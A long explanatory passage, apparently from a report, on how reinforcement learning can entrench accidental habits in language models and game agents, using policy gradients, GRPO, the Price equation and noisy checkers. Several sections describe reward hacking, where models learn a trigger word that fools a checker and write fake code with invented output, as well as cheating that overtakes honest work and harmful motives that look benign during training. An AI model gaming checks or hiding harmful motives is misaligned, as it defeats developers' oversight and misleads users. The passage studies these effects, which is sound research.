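The scaling of the steps matters because, under the simple rule, each press raises the preference by α(1 − *p*), which shrinks as pressing becomes more certain. On the machine that always gives a reward, with no baseline, an agent that had pressed *t* times in a row would still abstain with a probability of roughly 1/(α*t*). The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the agent is certain to abstain eventually.

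A popular variant, the natural policy gradient, divides each step by *p*(1 − *p*), which speeds up learning when the policy is already one-sided. Each press then raises the preference by α/*p*, which is never less than α. If the agent keeps pressing, its chance of abstaining shrinks geometrically, and the sum of these chances is finite, so it may never abstain. With a step size of 0.5 and an agent that starts out equally likely to press or abstain, the probability of pressing on every trial is about 24%. The probability of never pressing is the same, so in nearly half of all runs the agent repeats its first choice forever.

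Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general result in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. They defined an algorithm's committal rate as how fast its policy would close in on an action if it kept sampling that action. If an algorithm learns only from its own samples, either its shortfall from the best policy shrinks no faster than 1/*t*, or it has some chance of settling permanently on a worse action. Their theorem concerns worse actions, but an action that is merely useless is even easier to settle on, because the agent gains no reward by leaving it. It is less clear how this applies to language models, because developers usually train them with optimisers that rescale each step differently, and stop after a limited number of steps, whereas permanent settling is a result about unlimited training.

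### When the commoner habit has an advantage

With only two actions and no difference in reward, nothing favours the action that is ahead. Adding a third action that earns less changes this. Geodesic, a research group that works on AI alignment, analysed a policy with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. In such a policy the average push on each action's preference is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the two good actions earn 1 and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the bad one earns 0 and has a probability of 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so the pushes are

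- 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15 for the commoner good action,
- 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 for the rarer good action,
- 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 for the bad action.

Both good actions gain, but the commoner one gains more. The gap between their preferences, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, grows at a rate of

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (reward of the good actions − average reward).

This is positive as long as the first action is ahead and the policy still sometimes chooses the bad one. Its lead therefore keeps growing, and the action that started out more likely ends up dominating. Geodesic calls these "rich-get-richer dynamics".

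This pull is systematic, unlike the button agent's drift. If the two good actions are a correct answer with a pleasantry and a correct answer without one, training teaches the model to answer correctly and also entrenches whichever style it started with. The pleasantry can spread without contributing to the reward because it was already common among the rewarded answers.

When the two good actions start with equal probability, chance determines which one the policy comes to favour. Geodesic simulated runs that estimated each update from a small sample of actions, as real training does. Starting from the same even split, different runs finished with very different policies. The runs varied less with a larger batch and a lower learning rate. Random sampling gives one action a lead in the first few steps, and the same dynamics then enlarge it.

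An early lead can outweigh a difference in reward for a while. In another of the simulations, an honest approach to a task succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A policy that starts with little tendency to cheat learns the honest approach first and switches to cheating only after much more training. In the idealised version with exact gradients, it always switches eventually because cheating earns more reward. When two habits earn the same reward, training never corrects the early lead.

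Geodesic applies the same mathematics to a model's motives. If two patterns of reasoning lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, and whichever was more common at the start prevails. The researchers simulated a well-meaning pattern and a harmful one that behaved alike during training and differently afterwards. Runs with different starting mixtures looked identical throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the well-meaning pattern behaved well in new situations.

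Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models. Each model has one task and three actions, with a separate preference for each action. In a neural network, changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many others, and the researchers do not know how far their conclusions depend on treating the preferences as separate.

### One score for the whole answer

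A language model chooses one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, the training objective multiplied this sum by the answer's advantage, so every token got the same advantage.

Return to the group of eight answers, six of them right, with advantages of +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. Suppose the model opens with a pleasantry half the time, and does so in four of these eight answers. The pleasantry has no effect on correctness, so the two wrong answers fall among the eight at random. There are three possibilities:

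| Where the two wrong answers fall | Probability | Average push on the pleasantry |
|---|---|---|
| Both without the pleasantry | 21% | +0.29 |
| One with, one without | 57% | 0 |
| Both with the pleasantry | 21% | −0.29 |

The average change over many groups is zero, as with the button, but the pleasantry's probability still changes in 43% of groups because of errors in the algebra. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the mean squared advantage 1 in every group that has both right and wrong answers, so a token that never matters receives as large a multiplier as one that decides the result. In an answer of several hundred tokens, this noise affects all the incidental choices at once.

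Whole-answer credit can also create a length bias. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues averaged the per-token terms instead of summing them. Each token in a 200-token answer then has half the weight in the update of a token in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. A long wrong answer is therefore penalised less per token than a short wrong one, although the reward does not depend on length.

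### Why a shared cause gives a steady push

The humming machine had a contingency of 0.48 although its button did nothing, because the agent pressed more often when the machine was on. A policy gradient agent that hears the hum is not fooled by this. When the machine hums, the agent presses 80% of the time, so each press has a factor of +0.2 and each abstention −0.8. Reward follows both equally often, and four presses balance one abstention. The same happens when the machine is silent. The learning rule compares each press with how likely the agent was to press in that situation, which removes the influence of the hum. (A program learning from a recording that left out the hum would have no such protection.)

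The rule has no comparable protection when the shared cause lies within the answer. In the simulation of marked answers by Soubki and colleagues, each answer's hidden quality *z* comes from a normal distribution, and the answer carries the mark if

μ + γ*z* + √(1 − γ²) × ξ > 0,

where ξ is random noise, μ sets how common the mark is and γ sets how closely it follows quality. The policy selects whole answers, so when γ is positive, favouring the good ones also spreads the mark.

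To calculate the effect on the mark, Soubki and colleagues derive an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let *s* be an answer's trait score, here 1 if it has the mark and 0 if not. Let *T* be the average of *s* over all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. For each answer, define the weight

ω = probability after the update / probability before the update.

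A weight of 1.2 means the update made the answer 20% more likely. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average weight under the old policy, E[ω], is exactly 1.

The trait score of a given answer might itself change during the update, from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*. Averaging under the new policy is the same as averaging under the old one with each answer multiplied by its weight, so the new trait level is E[ω(*s* + Δ*s*)]. Subtracting the old level gives

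Δ*T* = E[ω(*s* + Δ*s*)] − E[*s*]
= E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] + E[ωΔ*s*]
= (E[ω*s*] − E[ω]E[*s*]) + E[ωΔ*s*]
= Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*].

The third line uses E[ω] = 1, and the bracket is the definition of a covariance. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism (2026)* explains that transmission in biology covers systematic differences between ancestors and their descendants, such as those due to mutation. For a language model, the transmission term is zero whenever the trait is a property of the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for traits inside the network, where an update may change how the model represents a concept.

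In one update, half the answers to a prompt are sound and half are poor. The mark appears on 80% of the sound answers and 20% of the poor ones.

| Answer | Probability before | Weight ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, marked | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Sound, unmarked | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Poor, marked | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Poor, unmarked | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of answers with the mark rises from 0.50 to 0.56. This increase matches the covariance, E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] = 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06. The weights in this example depend only on quality, so the share would level off at 80% once every answer was sound. Real updates can take it higher, because the more common of two equally good answers becomes even more common.

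The equation also confirms that training strengthens a trait only if the trait is more common among the better answers to the same prompt. Researchers who study cultural evolution split the selection term into a covariance between groups and an average covariance within them. If each prompt is a group, the covariance between groups is zero, because developers decide how often each prompt appears and training doesn't change that. A trait that is common on easy prompts therefore gains nothing from their high rewards.

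### Covariance without cause

The Price equation contains only the weights and the trait scores, not the reward or its causes. If the mark itself had earned the reward and produced the same four weights, the covariance would still be 0.06. A positive covariance therefore shows that training is spreading a trait, but not whether the trait helps.

For the same reason, a hitchhiker trait need not be superstitious. Soubki and colleagues define one as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target and whose average covariance over a stretch of training is not zero. Copying hints that are usually right can meet this definition, even though copying them causes reward for a model that can't do the sums.

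Soubki and colleagues' opening example illustrates the difficulty. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and the paper presents the long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment it cites, the biologist Malte Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. This was an imposed-action test, and it showed that a long tail contributes at least to mating success. The paper's other example fits better. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

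### From accounting to forecasting

The Price equation measures how much a trait spread, but its weights come from the updated model, so a developer has to run the update before calculating its effect. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism. Forecasting a whole run would require additional assumptions about how the equation's covariance term changes as the policy changes.

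Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, by Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The Price covariance combines every influence on a trait into one number. Van der Weij and colleagues instead ask which training pressures make a trait more common and quantify them, so that developers can deal with the cause of a harmful trait.

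The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training tasks make a language model more likely to reason about how to obtain reward. The toy model divides attempts at a task into those that use a given pattern of reasoning and those that do not. By the formula for the average push, the pattern spreads in proportion to the difference in success between the two kinds of attempt, which the post calls the skill gap. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model makes it. A pattern can therefore prevail either by working better from the start or by improving quickly enough to overtake attempts that do not use it.

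When a model trains in many environments, progress in one carries over to others. This helps a general pattern more than a collection of separate tricks, so adding environments can lead the model to favour the general pattern even if it rarely used it at first. In the simulations, the rarer the pattern was at the start, the more environments it took for the model to favour it, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

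A superstitious habit starts with a skill gap of zero, so in this model reward does not favour it at first. The assumption about practice explains how that can change. Suppose a language model opens 60% of its answers with a pleasantry and is equally good at algebra with and without one. It then gets one and a half times as much practice at algebra that follows a pleasantry. If the two skills are separate, the language model becomes better at algebra after a pleasantry, and this skill gap makes reward favour the pleasantry. Removing the pleasantry would then lower the score, because a habit that began by accident has become a cause of reward, though only for that language model.

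The size of this effect depends on the assumption that practice with the pattern does not improve performance without it. *Physics of RL* calls that assumption probably quite unrealistic. It is especially doubtful for a pleasantry, since a network uses mostly the same computation for algebra with or without one. The assumption is more plausible for habits that change how the model does the work, such as always writing a plan first.

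A limited forecast is possible from the starting model alone. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) considers a trait such as the logarithm of an answer's length and calculates how a small step towards higher reward would change its average. The calculation breaks the possible changes to the network into independent directions. For each direction *k*, let *r*ₖ measure how strongly it is associated with reward, *z*ₖ how strongly it is associated with the trait, and μₖ how much a small move in that direction alters the model's answers. To a first approximation,

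change in trait ≈ step size × Σ μₖ*r*ₖ*z*ₖ.

How fast a trait spreads depends on its covariance with reward, with more weight given to the directions in which the network changes most easily. Two traits with the same correlation with reward can therefore spread at different speeds. A trait that correlates positively with reward overall may even become less common if its negative associations with reward lie in the easy directions. *Steepest Paths First* uses this weighting to explain why ordinary training tends to lengthen answers at first, and why changing the prompt and the length limit can reverse the trend.

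The formula applies to the first step, and its inputs change with every later step. Even with perfect inputs, a calculation on the starting model could at best have given the odds of each habit. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began from the same even split ended with different habits because they happened to sample different actions early on.

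## What frequent reward, noisy reward and rare actions should do to an agent

People credit a useless action more when reward is frequent. A policy gradient agent's preference drifts without favouring either action, so the reward rate can only change how far it drifts. The variance of each step depends on the reward through the average of (*R* − *b*)², where *R* is the reward and *b* is the baseline. For a reward of 1 that arrives with probability *r*, this average is *r* with no baseline and *r*(1 − *r*) with a baseline of exactly *r*. GRPO rescales its advantages so that their mean square is 1 in every group with both right and wrong answers, and 0 in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

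| Reward rate | No baseline | Exact baseline | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Of these three learners, only the one without a baseline drifts further as reward becomes more frequent, which is what matching the human outcome-density effect would require. With a step size of 0.1, and if the variance stayed at its initial value, 1,000 trials would typically shift this learner's preference by about 0.7 at a reward rate of 20% and 1.4 at 80%. If the shift were toward pressing, an initially undecided agent would end up pressing on about 67% of trials at the lower reward rate and 80% at the higher one.

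The agent would be just as likely to end up pressing 33% or 20% of the time as 67% or 80%, so the average pressing rate over many agents stays at 50% whatever the reward rate. To detect the effect, an experimenter would have to measure how far each agent had moved from 50%.

### Learning the base rate and the effect together

People mostly err in one direction, towards believing that the action works. An agent that predicts rewards can make the same error. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* describes an account of such illusions as a product of ordinary associative learning, the gradual learning of which events go together. The best-known model of that process, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, predicts the reward on each trial as

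prediction = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × *A*,

where *w*₀ is a background estimate, *w*₁ is the estimated effect of pressing, and *A* is 1 if the agent pressed and 0 if it did not. After each trial, *w*₀ changes by α × (*R* − prediction), and so does *w*₁ if the agent pressed. A one-layer neural network trained to predict reward from its own action follows the same rule.

Both estimates start at zero. When an early press precedes a reward, the model has predicted too little, and both estimates rise although only the background one should. Trials without a press later expose the mistake and *w*₁ returns to zero, but this takes time. With a step size of 0.1 and a useless button, the average of *w*₁ after 40 trials is:

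| | Reward on 20% of trials | Reward on 80% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Presses on 20% of trials | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Presses on 50% of trials | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Presses on 80% of trials | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Both density effects found in people appear here. Frequent pressing also strengthens the illusion more when reward is frequent, as it did in the human experiments.

The size of the illusion is proportional to the gap between the true reward rate and the starting value of *w*₀. The average illusion is zero if *w*₀ starts at the true rate, and *w*₁ becomes negative if *w*₀ starts too high. This fits the egg experiments by Blanco and Matute, in which a preview of the true rate weakened the illusion when mutations were common and strengthened it when mutations were rare. A policy gradient agent would not show the strengthening effect. Any error in its baseline, high or low, adds the square of the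 error to the variance, so an accurate baseline can only reduce its drift.

The model fails to match people's judgments after long experience. With the frequencies García-Arch and colleagues used, *w*₁ would fall from 0.21 after 48 patients to about 0.01 after 288, but more than half of their participants kept giving the drug high ratings. An agent that does learn by this rule should be most superstitious early in training, and should recover if it keeps trying both actions.

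### The rarer result counts for more

In GRPO, the success rate also determines which answers have the most influence. If a share *m* of the answers to a prompt succeed, then, as Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the advantages are

success: +√((1 − *m*)/*m*)
failure: −√(*m*/(1 − *m*)).

At a success rate of 90%, a success scores about +0.33 and a failure −3. At 10%, a success scores +3 and a failure about −0.33. Successes and failures still have equal total weight, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) notes, because nine answers at 0.33 balance one at 3. But the rare outcome's weight all falls on one answer and its quirks, while the common outcome's weight is spread over nine answers with different quirks.

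An identity in Bay and Yearick's *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the consequence exact. They show that the update from a group is the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one. For an incidental habit such as a pleasantry, treated as a single choice with its own preference, this becomes

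push = σ × (share of right answers with the habit − share of wrong answers with the habit).

Suppose four of eight answers open with a pleasantry and one of the eight is wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33. The push toward the pleasantry is 0.33 × (3/7 − 1) = −0.19 if the wrong answer has one, and 0.33 × (4/7 − 0) = +0.19 if it does not. The wrong answer alone determines the direction of the push, however the seven right answers begin.

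Chance affects training mainly through the rarer outcome, so training encourages whatever happened to accompany a few successes on hard problems and discourages whatever accompanied a few failures on easy ones. Suppose an odd phrase that doesn't affect success appears in one answer in ten, and each group of ten answers contains a single success. In nine of every ten such groups, the success lacks the phrase, which then becomes slightly less common or stays the same. In the remaining group, the phrase gets a large boost. If each group instead contains a single failure, the phrase usually becomes slightly more common and occasionally becomes much less common. The changes average out to zero in both cases, but a sudden large increase in an odd phrase is more likely on hard problems.

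Small groups reduce the contrast. In a group of eight, a lone success can score at most √7, or about 2.65, while the formula gives 4.36 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds more generally that small groups give too little credit to successes on hard problems and penalize failures on easy ones too little. The lone success still has seven times the weight of each failure.

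Many groups have no influence because all their answers get the same reward. The probability of this for a group of *G* answers is *m*^*G* + (1 − *m*)^*G*, where *m* is the success rate. For groups of eight, it is under 1% at a success rate of 50% and 43% at a rate of 10% or 90%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no influence. Sampling from the recorded attempts gave a figure within two percentage points of that. In a simulated training run with 6,000 prompts, the formula also tracked the share of such groups almost perfectly from step to step.

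The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division by the standard deviation. Its mean squared advantages at the three reward rates in the first table are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08, close to those for an exact baseline. Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems in Big-Math supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. These are the problems where a single answer is most likely to determine the direction of a habit.

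### Actions the agent has seldom tried

Suppose an agent has two buttons, neither of which affects reward, and reward arrives on 80% of trials. The agent has pressed the left button thousands of times and correctly values it at 0.8. It then tries the right button three times. With probability 0.51, reward follows all three tries and the agent estimates the button's value at 1. With probability 0.38, reward follows two tries and the estimate is 0.67. With probability 0.10, reward follows at most one.

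A greedy learner always chooses the action with the highest estimate. If it values the right button at 1, it presses again, and more experience brings the estimate down towards 0.8. If it values the button at 0.67 or less, it returns to the left button and never finds out that the two are equal. Even if the agent corrected every flattering estimate perfectly, the average estimate over many such agents would be

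0.512 × 0.8 + 0.384 × 0.667 + 0.096 × 0.333 = 0.70.

The right button's true value is 0.80. A greedy agent stops pressing it only when its estimate has dropped below that, so every agent that abandons the button undervalues it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They proposed that it explains why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Denrell later showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias also arises when the learner still tries the worse-looking action, but less often, as most reinforcement learning agents do.

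One remedy is to start with optimistic estimates. *Greedy Strategies*, a section of a survey of reinforcement learning, recommends making them so high that only strong negative evidence can rule an action out. If the agent starts as though a reward had already followed each of ten presses of the right button, only three failures in a row would make it abandon that button at this stage. The probability of three such failures is 0.008.

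When reward is frequent, this underestimate matches human behavior, since people tend to underestimate how often a common outcome follows the rarer alternative. When reward is rare, the psychological theories predict that a learner will overvalue the rare action, but the same calculation still gives an underestimate. At a reward rate of 20%, the average estimate is 0.10, again 0.10 too low. An agent whose estimates all start at one half could show the human pattern for a while, because a few unrewarded tries would still leave its estimate of the rare action too high.

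It is also unclear whether people get stuck the way greedy learners do. In *The road not taken*, participants first formed a false impression that the more frequent option went with the more frequent outcome, and then chose freely between the options. Selective choice should have preserved the impression in one of the two groups. Instead, choices became more even over time, and the final estimates of the contingency averaged 0.02 and 0.04, neither reliably different from zero.

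A policy gradient agent has no separate estimate for each action, but its rare behaviours also change slowly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that the shift in a behaviour is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the behaviour's probability under the starting model. The same factor slows change in a one-sided preference. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no answer displayed could neither spread nor decline, even if it was correlated with quality.

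Q-learning, a method often used for games, makes the opposite error when it looks ahead. It values an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best action available afterwards, usually discounted for the delay. It treats the action with the highest estimate as the best, but often that estimate is highest only because of luck.

Suppose an agent tries each of five useless buttons in a room three times, with an 80% chance of reward each time. Its estimate for each button is correct on average, but the highest of the five estimates is 0.99 on average. With two buttons the figure is 0.92, and with one it is 0.80. The agent therefore prefers a door that leads to five buttons over a door that leads to one, although the rooms are equally good. This error, called maximisation bias, tends to shrink if the agent goes through the door and tries the overrated button again. An agent that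 learns from a fixed recording can't correct the error this way. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

### Earning reward and learning what causes it

To find out whether a button works, an agent has to leave it alone sometimes. If the button works, the agent can expect less reward on each of those trials. The table below covers 100 trials. The middle column assumes that pressing raises the chance of reward by 20 percentage points. The last column gives the standard error (the typical size of the error) in the agent's estimate of ΔP, assuming that pressing does nothing and reward arrives 80% of the time.

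| Presses in 100 trials | Rewards lost if the button works | Standard error of ΔP if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 90 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0 | No estimate possible |

In 2007 Helena Matute, Miguel Vadillo, Fernando Blanco and Serban Musca described this as a choice between being greedy and being well informed. Their simulations showed that acting at almost every opportunity is usually the best way to obtain a desired outcome, and that a learner that does this develops an illusion of control. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is rewarded only for obtaining the outcome, so its training gives it no reason to move up the table unless the designer adds one, for example by requiring some random actions.

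An agent can predict its rewards accurately without learning what causes them. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2010) observe in *Contingency is used to prepare for outcomes* that predicting whether an outcome will follow a cue requires only the probability of the outcome given the cue. An agent that always presses a useless button can learn that reward follows 80% of its presses. It never observes how often reward arrives without a press, so its prediction errors cannot reveal that the button has no effect.

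An agent that has some evidence can still reach the wrong conclusion if it ignores how uncertain that evidence is. If the agent presses a useless button on 90 of 100 trials, the button will show a contingency above +0.1 about one time in five. The simulations in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* showed that sensitivity to such chance correlations can produce illusions of control without any additional bias.

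A bias towards claiming control may also have some use. *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* found that people who overestimated their control after rewards were more likely to say they were in control when another player actually was (a correlation of 0.39). It also linked this bias to better adaptability.

### Checkers that make mistakes

With verifiable rewards, noise comes mostly from the checker. It may accept a wrong answer, a false positive, or reject a correct one, a false negative. Researchers often summarise its reliability as

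*J* = P(accepted | correct) − P(accepted | wrong),

the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This is a ΔP in which answering correctly is the action and acceptance is the reward.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates from which *J* can be calculated. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a *J* of 0.90. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a *J* of 0.50.

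Since a policy gradient agent's average update is proportional to ΔP, its preference for correct answers should grow when *J* is positive and shrink when *J* is negative. When *J* is zero, answering correctly has no more effect on reward than pressing the disconnected button, and the preference should drift. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same three outcomes for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. They tested these predictions by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 programming problems while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The results below are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

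| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. Rad and colleagues also predict that random noise with a positive *J* changes only the speed of learning, so a model with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. Their noisy runs ended well below the clean one, so they were too short to confirm this.

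In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, false positives appear to do more harm than false negatives. One possible explanation is GRPO's rescaling. In the theory, the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. A model that solves 13% of problems gets few rewards from a checker with no false positives, so the standard deviation is about 0.19 and the advantage is 1.6. With 70% false positives, the standard deviation is 0.44 and the advantage is 0.7. The checker with no false positives also produces more groups with identical rewards, which offsets much of this difference. Late in training, the other checker should do better in theory, because the error rate falls as 1/*t*² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/*t* if it sometimes does.

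This kind of noise should also leave the model with more accidental habits. It slows learning of the task but not the drift of useless preferences, because GRPO rescales the advantages in a noisy group to the same size as those in a clean one. If training takes twice as long, a useless preference will typically drift about 1.4 times as far.

GRPO can even turn very slight noise into a full-sized update. Suppose all eight answers are right, but the checker adds a random error of about 0.01 to each score. The differences between the scores contain no information, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them until the group has as much influence as any other. Under the simple rule, such slight noise would barely matter. Implementations of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this only suppresses errors that are small compared with the constant.

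Other experiments support the role of *J*, with some exceptions. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study by Ang Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. It did not learn when half were flipped, which makes *J* zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though *J* was 0.4. Some models have also improved on purely random rewards, which the theory does not predict. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the loss from noise permanent, because training then settles where the penalty balances the weakened reward.

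*J* is a much poorer guide when the errors depend on what the answer contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the success rate with a clean checker was 85.6%. The rate levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

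The reason is that the word has its own ΔP. If 20% of answers are correct and few contain the word, *J* is close to 1, but adding the word raises the chance of acceptance by 0.8. Training therefore reinforces both correctness and use of the word. Once every answer contains the word, the checker accepts everything, *J* is zero, and being correct no longer raises the chance of acceptance. When the word was "Certainly", the model still did mostly sound arithmetic after opening with it, but when the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output.

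Using the word is reward hacking, because the word does cause the reward. But coincidence helped decide which hacks the models found. When Egashira and colleagues tried many three-token phrases as triggers, rare phrases that tended to accompany correct answers became more common and stopped the model's progress early. Rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers faded and did no harm. A phrase can thus spread at first because it happens to accompany correct answers, and later because it earns reward itself.

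Systematic false negatives were less damaging. One checker rejected every answer in English, but the models still learned the arithmetic after a delay, and one of them did so by switching to Chinese.

### Human findings and algorithmic predictions

The last column separates predictions that experiments have tested from those that rest on calculation.

| Condition | Human finding | Algorithmic prediction | Basis |
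|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reward | Stronger illusion | Wider drift in a policy gradient agent only if it has no baseline; early illusion in a reward predictor that starts from zero | Calculation |
| Frequent action | Somewhat stronger illusion, mainly when reward is frequent | Same pattern early on in the reward predictor; no average push on a policy gradient agent | Calculation |
| Accurate expectation of reward | Weaker illusion when reward is frequent, stronger when it is rare | Same in the reward predictor; less drift at any reward rate in a policy gradient agent | Calculation |
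| Rare successes or failures | No direct counterpart | In GRPO, a lone success or failure decides the direction of incidental habits | Calculation; share of wasted groups tested on problem records and in simulation |
| Rare action | Undervalued when reward is frequent; weak evidence of the reverse when it is rare | Greedy learner undervalues it at any reward rate | Calculation; weak support in one test on people |
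| Watching another's actions | Similar illusion | Identical learners given the same record reach the same estimates | True by construction |
| Random variation in reward size | Little difference | More drift under the simple rule; in GRPO, mainly in groups that would otherwise teach nothing | Calculation |
| Random checker errors | Not part of these experiments | Learning if *J* is positive, drift if zero, unlearning if negative | Tested on language models, with exceptions |
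| Longer training | Illusion often persists | Fades in a reward predictor that keeps trying both actions; persists in a greedy learner | Calculation |

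## Agents trained from scratch in games and simulations

Most of the predictions about reward rates and rare actions are based on calculation. Agents trained from random weights are well suited to testing them because they have no habits learned from human text. Researchers have noticed apparently superstitious behaviour in several such agents but have seldom tested its cause.

### The walk to the corner

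Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained agents on four video games designed to lead a learner away from the best strategy. They used A2C, a policy gradient method whose baseline is the network's own estimate of future reward. The agents saw only the screen. In three of the games, the agents' main failures had little to do with superstition. In one of these, flowers gained value as they grew, and once the agent became quick enough to pick them as seedlings, its score fell.

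In the fourth game, Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can give points to three bankers. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps. The red one takes 7 and returns 15 after 60 steps, and the blue one takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. Early in training, the agent invested with all three by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them, because investing takes away points immediately, and later went back to investing with only the green banker.

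The agent learned the same routine in all five training runs. It collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to a far corner and waited. When the banker reappeared, it ran back, invested again and returned to its corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The payout arrives wherever the agent stands, so waiting next to the banker would have earned more.

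The rules of the game therefore show that going to the corner does not cause the payout, but they do not explain how the habit arose. Bontrager and colleagues assumed that the agent had wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the points arrived, and they compared the agent to Skinner's pigeons. They based this assumption on recordings of play and did not test it experimentally.

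They also noticed that the walk takes about as long as the green banker's delay, which suggests another explanation. Their version of A2C learned from five steps of play at a time, so it could connect an investment to a payout 30 steps later only if its estimate of future reward rose in between. When the agent stands still, the screen shows little about how much time has passed. When it walks, its position indicates how long ago it invested. Walking did not cause the payout, but it may have helped the agent learn that investing leads to one.

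The clock explanation accounts for some facts that luck does not easily explain. In every run, the agents settled on a far corner and kept walking there even though they lost points by doing so. They also ignored the two bankers with longer delays, though Bontrager and colleagues suggest that a larger board might have changed this. Adding a visible countdown to the screen could test the explanation. If the agents walk to keep track of time, those trained with the countdown should not need the walk.

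### Rewards earned by other players

The developers of Ubisoft's Roller Champions agents increased the batch size because they expected shared rewards to make players superstitious. In most versions, players also receive a penalty whenever the opposing team earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* does not compare batch sizes or measure how often players took useless actions, so the effect of the larger batch size is unknown.

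The developers also credit action masking with overcoming superstition. Masking removes any action a player cannot currently perform, such as a dash that is still recharging. Without masking, choosing the dash then does nothing, like pressing the disconnected button, and any reward or penalty that follows is a coincidence. Before they added masking, training was unstable, and when it included penalties, it eventually produced players that did nothing.

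Players might have stopped acting because training blamed their actions for penalties that the other team had caused. But masking also leaves fewer actions to explore, which could have stabilised training by itself. (Counterfactual methods, which estimate what the team would have earned without one player's action, deal with shared rewards more directly.)

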